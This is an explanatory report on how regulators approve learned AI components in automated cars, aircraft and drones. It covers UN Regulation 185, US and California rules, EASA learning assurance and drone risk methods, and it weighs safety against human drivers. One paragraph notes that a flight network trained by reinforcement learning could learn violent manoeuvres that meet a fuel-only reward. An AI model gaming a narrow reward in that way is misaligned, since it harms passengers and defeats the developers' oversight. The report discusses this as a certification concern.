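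Monitoring could reveal dangers before they cause crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on warning signs in a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance best separated crashes from normal driving, with a score of 0.883, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time. But the dataset comes from human drivers, and following distance gives no warning of faults such as illegally passing a school bus.

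The rules are meant to apply equally to any technology, and countries disagree about whether learned components need extra requirements. Japan wants the forum to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to see how such a system reached a decision or to reproduce that decision after an accident. The Netherlands has proposed checking how a company manages its AI, from data collection to monitoring, instead of testing each product or re-approving each updated model. Companies would then release improvements faster, but also new faults like the one in Waymo's school-bus update.

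### What is a "competent and careful" driver?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that nobody can measure whether a car meets this standard, because the draft did not define the human baseline or how to show that a car matches it. Draft guidance from July 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets the maker choose the method. The maker must explain how it interprets the phrase and allow for national differences. It can combine several approaches, and none counts as better than the others by default.

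One approach compares the car with a reference driver, such as a mathematical model of an attentive person. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, and the car brakes but hits the pedestrian at 3 m/s. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² would stop 25 centimetres short, so the car fails. A reference driver who brakes equally hard but takes a full second to react would hit the pedestrian at 6 m/s, so the car passes. The result therefore depends on a quarter-second difference in the assumed reaction time. Waymo's comparison of its car with an attentive human in the Santa Monica collision depended on a similar assumption.

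Another approach is to check whether the car behaves as a careful driver would. A careful driver slows down before passing a parked van that hides a crossing, so a car that passes the van at full speed fails, however quickly it can brake. This catches mistakes that comparing reactions misses, but somebody has to list the careful behaviours, and the list will have gaps.

Makers could also start from crash data on real drivers, though the average driver is not always competent or careful. The guidance says that such data need to be selected and interpreted appropriately.

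The Alliance prefers objective measures for specific scenarios. These would be easier to check, but each would still need a number for how well a good driver does in that scenario. While researchers work on such numbers, it is reasonable for the guidance to let makers choose their own comparison, but a maker can then pick whichever one makes its car look best. Authorities could limit this by having the maker choose its reference driver before the tests and report results for a range of reaction times.

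### Who is bound, and from when

Regulation 185 is not yet binding on anyone. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) told the parties to the 1958 Agreement, the treaty behind the regulation, that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It should therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News reported that this would happen in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185. An earlier regulation on automated lane keeping followed the same procedure, from a notice in July 2020 to entry into force in January 2021, and now has 57 parties, according to the United Nations.

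Regulation 185 will bind every party to the 1958 Agreement that has not objected or opted out. These countries recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer with an approval from one country does not have to repeat the process in the others.

The United States, Canada and China belong to a 1998 agreement rather than the 1958 Agreement. The 1998 agreement covers Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and does not involve approvals. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text into national law. A party that decides it cannot do so gives the forum its reason in writing. The process can be slow. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, cites a 2018 global regulation on electric vehicle safety. NHTSA added concepts from it to a federal standard in December 2024 and kept self-certification.

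The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, at first only for small production runs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving cars to the standard of "careful and competent" human drivers, which is almost the same test as the UN's. It also makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised car drives itself. China told the forum in January that its national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

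### The United States: certify first, recall later

US federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that manufacturers can check for themselves whether their vehicles comply. The existing standards cover equipment and crash protection, but not how well software drives. A robotaxi built from an ordinary car with a steering wheel and pedals therefore needs no federal approval for its driving software. Sidley notes that most American robotaxis are built this way.

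Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is an exception because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. In July 2022 Zoox announced that it had self-certified the vehicle. Almost two and a half years later, in December 2024, NHTSA reported several apparent violations of the standards after examining the basis for the certification, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025).

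On 30 July 2026 Zoox received the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi service. It allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Under the exemption's conditions, NHTSA will issue operational authorizations that can expand as the technology matures. This comes close to a federal driving permit, but a company that puts equally new software into an ordinary car that meets the equipment rules needs no such authorization.

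Otherwise, NHTSA acts after cars are on the road. It requires companies to report crashes, investigates patterns, and can press for a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. The agency plans to turn the crash-reporting order into a lasting rule, according to Sidley. NHTSA has said it will keep using its defect powers while it develops requirements for how automated vehicles drive.

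Those requirements are some way off. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for them. It is also updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017 and will take comments until at least July 2027. The update may add chapters on safety cases, roadworks and remote assistance. NHTSA's more immediate changes adapt equipment rules to cars without drivers. A proposal of October 2026 would drop the requirement for manual turn-signal controls in such cars and standardise optional cyan lamps that show when a car is driving itself, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*.

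Congress has not passed a law on self-driving cars. A House panel advanced a bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, in February 2026. It would require makers to write a safety case and submit it to NHTSA, but Smart Cities Dive reports that the draft let them certify the safety case themselves. The bill would also override state laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Earlier versions introduced in 2017 and 2021 failed, as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* recounts.

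A separate highway bill would create a federal framework for driverless trucks. It passed its House committee 62 to 2 in May, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but never reached a vote of the full House. Land Line (*Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*) expects Congress to extend the existing highway law instead and leave the matter to the next Congress in 2027.

### California's permits

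States fill part of the gap. California requires a permit before a driverless car uses its roads, and it adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026. A company has to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each stage of testing requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

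That mileage can reveal only very bad driving. After 100,000 miles without an injury crash, a regulator can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate is below 30 injury crashes per million miles. That limit is about eight times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The permit decision therefore rests mostly on the safety case, which is now compulsory. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the safety case has to cover at least 14 areas and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) will judge its substance, with outside experts if necessary. The DMV has to find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

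The rules also give officials more ways to act once cars are in service. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must order their fleets out of it within two minutes. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives, without withdrawing the permit. In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways but still allowed them on other streets.

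California's rules may not last in their present form. The state's branch of the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, has promised to sue, and the SELF DRIVE Act could override the rules. Covington also notes that some of the state's design requirements may conflict with NHTSA's authority over vehicle equipment.

### Objections to safety cases and recalls

A company writes a safety case to get permission, so it has a reason to look for evidence in its own favour. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Defenders of safety cases reply that this one was badly made, and that good practice requires authors to record the doubts they considered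 and independent reviewers to look for more. Monitoring after release also helps, because it can show that a convincing claim in the safety case was wrong.

But reviewers must see what the recordings contain to find a gap such as the missing wheelchair users. Companies objected to California's use of outside experts, fearing for their trade secrets, and the DMV answered that contracts would keep the material confidential. Reviewers also need the skill to understand what they see. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that outside testers could assess a system across the full range of real situations, and it considers any review of company processes subjective. The Alliance speaks for companies that would face these reviews,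 but the concern is fair. Self-certification doesn't solve the problem, though, because it leaves only the maker to judge the evidence. The UN forum has set up a workshop, running until November 2028, where authorities can compare how they apply the new rules.

The main objection to the American system is that recalls come after unsafe cars are already on the road. NHTSA replies in effect that it can act on a pattern before anyone is hurt, as it did after Waymo's cars hit chains and gates. In November 2026 the agency scheduled a workshop on making recalls faster, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). But a fast repair can still fail, as Waymo's repair for closed freeway lanes did.

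A weakness of approval before sale is that the software changes after the authority has examined it. Requiring a new approval for every update would delay repairs, but exempting updates would let new faults through. California requires a permit change for seven kinds of modification, such as a different level of automation or new days of operation, and some of these involve more test miles and a revised safety case. The UN forum plans to consider thresholds for system updates in its next phase of work, with draft rules due by January 2029.

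## How are learned components certified for aircraft and drones?

A regulator must approve an aircraft's design, including its software, before the design enters service. For learned components, regulators in Europe and the United States have started with roles in which a failure would do limited harm. For small drones, an authority can restrict where the drone flies instead of demanding proof that its controller is safe.

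### What a network cannot satisfy in DO-178C

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, lists objectives that developers must meet and document. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect a failure could have.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

At levels A to C, developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Developers must trace these requirements to code and tests, but they cannot trace them to a network's weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes a second problem, with test coverage.

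Coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. If a braking program has a line that runs only on wet roads and no test runs it, either a test is missing or the line should not be there. A network has hardly any such lines, because it performs the same multiplications and additions for every image. A single random input can therefore achieve 100% coverage, which meets the objective but is no evidence that anyone has tested the network properly.

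Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or code coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a network can meet the remaining objectives if it stops learning before it enters service. Engineers train the network while designing the whole system, then give it to the programmers as a finished design to implement. They write the high-level requirements in ordinary text and test against them. This works because level D omits the objectives that are difficult for a network to meet, so it does not help a developer who needs level C.

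The avionics maker Collins Aerospace chose a level D function for its first attempt. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small network that suggests the best cruising altitude, which the pilot can accept or reject. It replaces an algorithm that needed more computing power. Collins, where Cofer works, gave the US regulator, the FAA, a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training and its test results. The FAA then approved a method for showing that the network complies with existing rules. The older algorithm presumably also gave Collins a correct answer to check the network against for any input, as lookup tables do for collision-avoidance networks.

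### Learning assurance, step by step

For more demanding roles, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes learning assurance. This means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the component meets its requirements and handles new or slightly altered inputs. A camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft can illustrate the steps.

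Developers first define the task and the operating conditions, called the operational design domain. Suppose a camera-based system must warn of a collision between two light aircraft approaching head-on at 60 m/s each. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and react, and for the aircraft to respond. The two aircraft close 1,500 metres in that time, so the system must give its warning at least that far away. At that distance, an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan and a body 1.3 metres high is about 19 pixels wide and two or three tall in a camera with 50 pixels per degree. The operational design domain must specify the light, visibility, backgrounds, speeds and types of aircraft for which this requirement holds.

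Developers then collect data that cover those conditions. Four kinds of light, five backgrounds, six types of aircraft and five distances make 600 combinations, so even a large collection may contain no glider against snow at 1,500 metres. Developers check the labels and divide the images into three sets, one for training, one for choosing between versions of the network and one for the final test. If images from the same flight appear in both the training and test sets, a network that has memorised the flight will seem to have learned the task.

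Training takes place on the ground. The developers record the data, settings and tools so that an auditor can trace how they produced each version of the network. If they claim that their training software reliably produces a safe network, they have to qualify that software too. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training software as little as possible and to concentrate on the finished network.

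Developers then verify the trained network on the test set. EASA also wants a numerical bound on how much worse the network could do on new data. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to n independent test cases. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most

observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n)

If the network misses 2% of 10,000 independent images, its true miss rate is at most 3.2%. But images from the same flight resemble each other. If the 10,000 images come in equal numbers from 20 flights, only the flights are independent, so the sample size is 20 and the bound rises to 29%. Developers therefore need many separate flights more than many images. The bound also applies only to flights drawn from the same conditions as the test flights. Developers also test how the network responds to noise and to conditions at the edge of its domain.

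Finally, developers verify the network again on the flight computer. Training usually uses large processors and precise arithmetic, while a flight computer may store each weight in eight bits. This rounding could lower the score for a distant aircraft from 0.51 to 0.49, just below the threshold for a warning. The flight software must also prepare the images exactly as the training software did.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design going down one side and testing up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Retraining the network means repeating much of this process. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that researchers are still developing methods to certify retrained models.

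These steps produce better evidence than a single accuracy score, but the central claim remains statistical. Even a careful developer can overlook a condition when defining the domain, and then neither the training data nor the tests will contain it.

### EASA's levels and its first proposed rules

EASA also classifies AI into four levels by the role it leaves to people, and describes them in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026).

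| AI level | Relationship between AI and people | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting recorded flight data |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide | Traffic warnings, cruising altitude advice |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions under human oversight | Flying an agreed route change while the pilot supervises |
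| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | A passenger drone with no pilot |

These AI levels are separate from software levels A to E. The cruising altitude adviser is level 1 AI and level D software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only if they are at software level C or lower and were trained in advance on labelled examples. That excludes them from functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, such as most primary flight controls. EASA also does not let a developer lower a network's software level merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

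On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. It sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics for AI levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace reports that it applies to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

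Until the rules exist, developers can use EASA's concept papers, which set out what the agency expects to require. In the 2024 edition, EASA says the objectives can be used in certification projects but are not definitive guidance. On 3 June 2026 the agency proposed a new edition that adds level 3 AI, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and it consulted on the proposal until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

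Reinforcement learning fits the five steps poorly because it does not use a fixed set of examples with right answers, such as the images used to train a network that detects aircraft. For a network that learns to fly by reinforcement learning, reviewers have to examine the simulator and the reward instead. If the reward counts fuel but not passenger comfort, the network may learn violent manoeuvres that meet every target its developers measured.

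A more disputable idea in the new edition is that a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for a software level one step lower, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the edition's opening chapters. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. This could bring useful warning systems into cockpits sooner. However, an estimate of how much a system helps would reduce what its developer has to prove about how it fails.

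### The FAA's approach and the joint standard

EASA is writing general rules before applying them to products. The FAA instead settles each unusual case with the applicant and then draws general guidance from the results. Its 2024 roadmap begins with "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, rather than "learning" AI, which changes in service. It also favours starting with low-risk uses such as drones, experimental aircraft and advice to pilots. The FAA's method let Collins proceed without waiting for new rules, but an agreement about one altitude adviser is of limited help to the next applicant.

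Manufacturers want a standard that both agencies accept, as both accept DO-178C. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft limited to supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, and to software level C or below. The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control.

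The first American ballot, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on the gaps that reinforcement learning would leave in the standard is due in June 2027.

EASA worries that the draft will come too late to support the European rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network rather than on what the network does. Its officials want applicants to measure properties of the finished network, including its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs.

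The FAA's objection has merit, because a well-documented process can produce a bad network. But measurements of the finished network are only as good as the test data, and a reviewer can judge that data only by looking at how the developers collected it. An applicant will therefore need evidence about both the development process and the finished network. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agencies agreed in June 2026 to harmonise approvals for advanced aviation technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems. The announcement did not settle their disagreement over ED-324.

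### A traffic detector for small aircraft

PilotEye is the best-known attempt to certify a network at level C. The Swiss company Daedalean developed it with the American avionics maker Avidyne. The system uses cameras on the aircraft to look for hazards and alerts the pilot. It supplements conventional traffic displays, which depend mainly on signals from other aircraft and so can miss gliders, drones and birds. Avidyne (2023) states that the pilot remains responsible for looking out for traffic.

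*Daedalean PilotEye*, a profile from the American pilots' association AOPA, reports that the system's neural networks, which do not learn in flight, can identify objects from a few pixels. It suggests that the system scans more accurately than a pilot but gives no error rates, so readers cannot check the comparison.

One error rate that matters is the share of conflicting aircraft that the detector misses. Suppose the pilot misses half of them and the detector misses a tenth. If the misses are independent, both fail in 5% of cases. But AOPA notes that the detector gets worse as visibility deteriorates, as do pilots' eyes. In haze the two may miss the same aircraft, which would raise the figure above 5%. Daedalean has been working on adding infrared cameras, which would help make the misses more independent.

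The rate of false alarms also matters. If the system gives one false alarm an hour and a real conflict occurs once in 50 hours, then about 98% of its alarms are false, even if it never misses an aircraft. Pilots may begin to ignore it. They may also look outside less because they trust it, and then the pilot and system together could perform worse than the pilot alone. Developers can't measure these effects with test images, so they also need trials with pilots.

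Avidyne applied for approval in December 2021, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. The expected date has since slipped. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025, and AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) gave the end of 2025. By mid-2025 the project had passed two of its four audits, which the FAA and EASA conduct in parallel. An EASA manager then suggested that a traffic detector might be certified in early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

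In January 2026 the defence drone maker Destinus bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. The announcement by Destinus (2026) refers to Daedalean's "certified" technologies but does not identify a certificate for PilotEye. EASA's September 2026 account of its AI work does not mention one, so there is no public confirmation that the detector has been approved, nearly five years after the application.

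### Drones and the people below them

How often a drone can acceptably crash depends on how many people are underneath. Suppose a drone up to 3 metres across endangers everyone in an area of 80 square metres when it crashes, and an authority accepts one death on the ground per million flight hours. Over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.08 people on average, so the drone may crash no more than once in 80,000 flight hours. Over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, the limit is once in 1,600 hours. This calculation assumes that everyone is outdoors and every hit is fatal.

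For drones, European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS published version 2.5 in 2024. An operator first finds the drone's ground risk class from its size, its speed and the number of people below. Measures such as a parachute can lower the class. The operator then assesses the chance of meeting other aircraft. Together, the two results give a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the authority requires about the drone, the crew and the organisation.

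This table gives the levels for a drone of up to 3 metres and 35 m/s, in airspace with little other traffic. The last column assumes a parachute that reduces the class by two, the largest reduction.

| People below, per square kilometre | Ground risk class | Level without parachute | Level with parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None except those taking part | 1 | II | II |
| 20 | 4 | III | II |
| 1,000 | 6 | V | III |
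| 20,000 | 7 | VI | IV |

The same controller can therefore need extensive evidence to fly over a city but very little to fly over a closed field. Because the field may lie beside a town, SORA also requires containment, which means keeping the drone inside its permitted area. For the stricter grades of containment, no single failure must be able to carry the drone past a buffer around that area.

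A simple circuit, separate from the learned controller, can limit how far a multirotor travels past a boundary by cutting its motors when it crosses. At 30 m/s and a height of 60 metres, the drone falls for 3.5 seconds and travels 105 metres horizontally, ignoring wind and air resistance. If the circuit takes a second to act, the drone travels another 30 metres, so the buffer beyond the boundary must be at least 135 metres wide. This holds whatever the learned controller does, as long as an independent mechanism also limits the drone's speed and height. Like the backup controllers in cars, the circuit needs its own trustworthy measurement of position.

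Containment does not protect the people inside the area or stop another aircraft from flying into it. To reduce the risk of collision with other aircraft, SORA sets targets for detecting and avoiding traffic. In the middle class of air risk, the system must cut collisions to about a third of the rate that would otherwise occur, and in the highest class to a tenth. A learned detector can be used if tests show that the whole system achieves the required reduction.

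### American rules and the delivery record

US rules ordinarily require operators to keep small drones in sight, but delivery companies have flown farther under waivers, exemptions and certificates designed for air carriers. For the aircraft itself, the FAA has sometimes accepted long flight tests instead of a detailed review of the software. Matternet's M2 was certified this way in 2022, becoming the first delivery drone with a standard type certificate. Flight tests suit learned components because they don't require examining how the controller works internally, but the limited number of test hours supports only modest claims.

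In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for flying drones beyond the operator's sight. The rules would divide operations into five categories by the number of people below, and makers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards instead of obtaining a type certificate. Drones would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position. They would also have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, but only in busier airspace or over the most crowded areas, which is where a learned detector would be most useful.

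Developers are preparing for such requirements. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* describes one version that receives other aircraft's signals and a larger one that adds radar. Both use the FAA's ACAS X algorithms to choose manoeuvres, so neither needs a neural network for that decision.

The largest drone delivery record comes from Zipline, which began in Rwanda in 2016. By 2025 it had reported more than 100 million autonomous miles without a serious injury. At 60 mph that is about 1.7 million flight hours, which by the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8 serious injuries per million hours. This is strong evidence that Zipline's operation as a whole is safe, and is close to the amount needed to demonstrate a rate below one per million hours. It is weaker evidence that the controllers are safe, because many of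 the flights crossed thinly populated country and the aircraft carry parachutes.

A record without injuries can include serious failures. In 2024, two Amazon drones cut their motors in the rain and fell on the company's own test site. The same fault over a shopping street would have put people at risk, so an authority deciding whether to let an operator move from farmland to a city needs to know the number of crashes and emergency landings as well as injuries.

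## Is it enough to be safer than human drivers on average?

An authority can set a drone's crash limit according to the number of people below. Automated cars can be compared with the human drivers they would replace. Safety engineers say that an automated car has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm per mile than human drivers do in comparable conditions. Supporters of driverless cars often consider this enough to allow them. Critics such as Koopman consider it necessary but insufficient.

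### What waiting costs

Crashes killed 36,640 Americans in 2025, about 100 a day, according to Reason's *The People Fighting Technology That Could Save Thousands of Lives* (2026). If automated cars could prevent some of these deaths, delaying them until they improve means more people die.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a simple model that calculates the deaths in each year with and without automated cars. The user enters assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars, how much they travel, how safe the cars are at first, and how quickly they and ordinary cars improve. The model does not predict any of these inputs. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the many futures that the researchers examined.

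| | Release when 10% safer than human drivers | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives in the near term in most of the 500 futures, and in the long term in all of them. *The Enemy of Good*, the full report, states the long-term result more cautiously. Waiting never led to fewer deaths, but the totals could be similar if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use. Kalra and Groves thought such improvement implausible.

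Slightly safer cars save few lives by themselves. If cars that are 10% safer drive a tenth of all miles, they prevent 1% of deaths, or about 400 a year out of 40,000. Most of the 1.1 million lives are saved in later decades, when the cars are far safer and drive most of the miles. The result therefore depends on the assumption that early sales speed up both adoption and improvement. Waymo's experience casts some doubt on the assumption about improvement, since the company reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes with a fleet of only a few thousand cars. If that figure is right, Waymo has already passed the 90% threshold for such crashes, and the choice between 10% and 90% matters more for its competitors.

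A regulator also could not tell when a car had become 10% safer. Demonstrating a death rate 20% below the human rate takes about 11 billion miles of driving, and demonstrating a 10% difference would take roughly four times as many. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure whether a car has reached a given threshold. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the best time for release was probably between the two extremes. Her husband was president of Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, though RAND states that this did not influence the work.

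Physicians now make the argument from Waymo's record instead of a forecast. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organised Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths* in May 2026. Its 20 founding signatories write that the effect on public health could rival that of seat belts if Waymo's results hold as fleets grow. They want every operator to report its mileage, and independent auditors to check the crash data against police reports, insurance claims and medical records. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) notes that Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed study that the letter cites. Slotkin told Axios that neither organiser has a financial interest in a self-driving company. Researchers in Toronto who analysed data from Waymo and NHTSA also see great potential to prevent injuries,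 but call for regulation and oversight, according to University of Toronto's *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*

The few serious crashes in Waymo's record also support the physicians' case. Slotkin, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes three, in which two people died and one was seriously injured, and writes that the Waymo car was not at fault in any of them. One was the January 2025 chain collision in San Francisco. In another, a driver fleeing the police ran a red light and hit a Waymo car. In the third, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, and a hit-and-run driver then struck and killed the rider.

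In a New York Times essay quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Slotkin compares the situation to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works too well to withhold. This is a good argument for expansion on the kinds of street where Waymo has its record. It is weaker elsewhere, because a trial tests one fixed treatment on a defined group of patients, while Waymo keeps changing its software and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. The record also doesn't yet settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that this would take a billion miles.

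### What an average can hide

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a country in which every car is automated and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in marked school crossings, hit by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. He does not expect this to happen, but uses the example to show that few people would accept the result, even though it saves 30,000 lives a year.

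Part of the objection is about who gets hurt. Koopman uses the term "risk hot spot" for a pattern of harms that share a feature, and considers it especially serious if the harm falls on a vulnerable group, such as children or construction workers. People outside the car may also face added risk for little benefit. In another of his examples, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall, but people who cannot afford the rides are worse off.

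*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that courts judge the act that caused the harm. Forty years of perfect driving do not excuse running a red light while drunk, nor does saving a thousand lives excuse killing one person through negligence. The paper proposes holding a manufacturer responsible whenever its software drives in a way that would be negligent for a human driver.

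Supporters can answer that a court punishes one driver, whereas a regulator chooses between two sets of casualties. Regulators faced such a choice with airbags. According to Slotkin, early airbags inflated forcefully enough to kill some people in low-speed crashes, mostly children and small adults. Regulators kept airbags but let carmakers reduce the force, and the new designs had reached most cars by 1998. Slotkin cites this as evidence that fear of a good technology fades. It also supports Koopman, because a known danger to children still had to be fixed even though airbags saved lives.

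The human average is a doubtful target because the most dangerous drivers raise it. Suppose drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and crash 15 times as often per mile as sober ones. If the sober crash rate is 1, the average is 0.98 + 0.30, or 1.28. A car that is 10% safer than this average has a rate of 1.15, so a sober driver who switches to it faces 15% more risk. A large enough margin removes this problem, since a car that is 95% safer than average has a rate of 0.064, far below the sober driver's.

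A comparison of averages can also make the software look safer than it is when the cars also have other safety equipment. Koopman and Widen cite Noah Goodall's estimate that cars with one driver-assistance feature crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off. The cars still did much better than the national fleet, whose average car lacked their other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking.

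Finally, total harm can rise even when harm per mile falls. If cars are 10% safer per mile but cheap rides make people travel 20% farther, deaths rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Koopman therefore prefers to count deaths per capita, and includes passengers who switch to robotaxis from safer buses and trains. One reader of his essay replied that a count of deaths leaves out the value of new trips.

### Half the injuries, twice the risk to road workers

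Suppose traffic in a region injures 1,000 people a year, and automated cars would change the numbers as follows.

| People injured per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Road workers (2,000 people) | 20 | 40 |
| Everyone else (1,000,000 people) | 980 | 460 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

A road worker's yearly risk rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, while everyone else's falls by more than half. The increase would be hard to notice at first. If automated cars drove only 5% of the region's miles, they would injure about two workers a year instead of the one human drivers would have injured, and it could take many years to tell that difference from chance.

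Four standards in current use or discussion lead to different decisions.

| Standard | Decision on these cars |
|---|---|
| A better average | Allow them |
| No group made worse off | Refuse them, or keep them away from roadworks |
| A competent driver in every situation | Depends on how the 40 workers get hurt |
| Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable | Depends on what it would cost to protect the workers |

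A German government ethics commission concluded in 2017 that automated cars must promise less harm than human driving before the state can license them. The commission also wanted to minimise the risk to vulnerable road users, but Koopman and Widen write that the German car industry has taken being safer than human drivers on average as its guide.

The second standard appears in a 2020 ethics report for the European Commission, which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. Refusing to allow the cars at all would spare 20 workers, but 520 other people would be injured. Keeping the cars away from roadworks is much better. If human drivers handled those stretches and nothing else changed, injuries would fall to 480 and no group would be worse off. The standard also needs a list of groups fixed in advance, because an authority that tests 100 groups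 whose risk has not changed, each at the 5% significance level, will wrongly find about five of them worse off.

The third standard depends on whether a careful driver would have avoided the injuries, not on how many there were. The cars fail if they hit workers after driving between cones that a careful person would have respected, but they may pass, despite the higher number of injuries, if the workers stepped out too late for any driver to stop. The UN's "competent and careful" driver is a looser test because makers can choose how to apply it.

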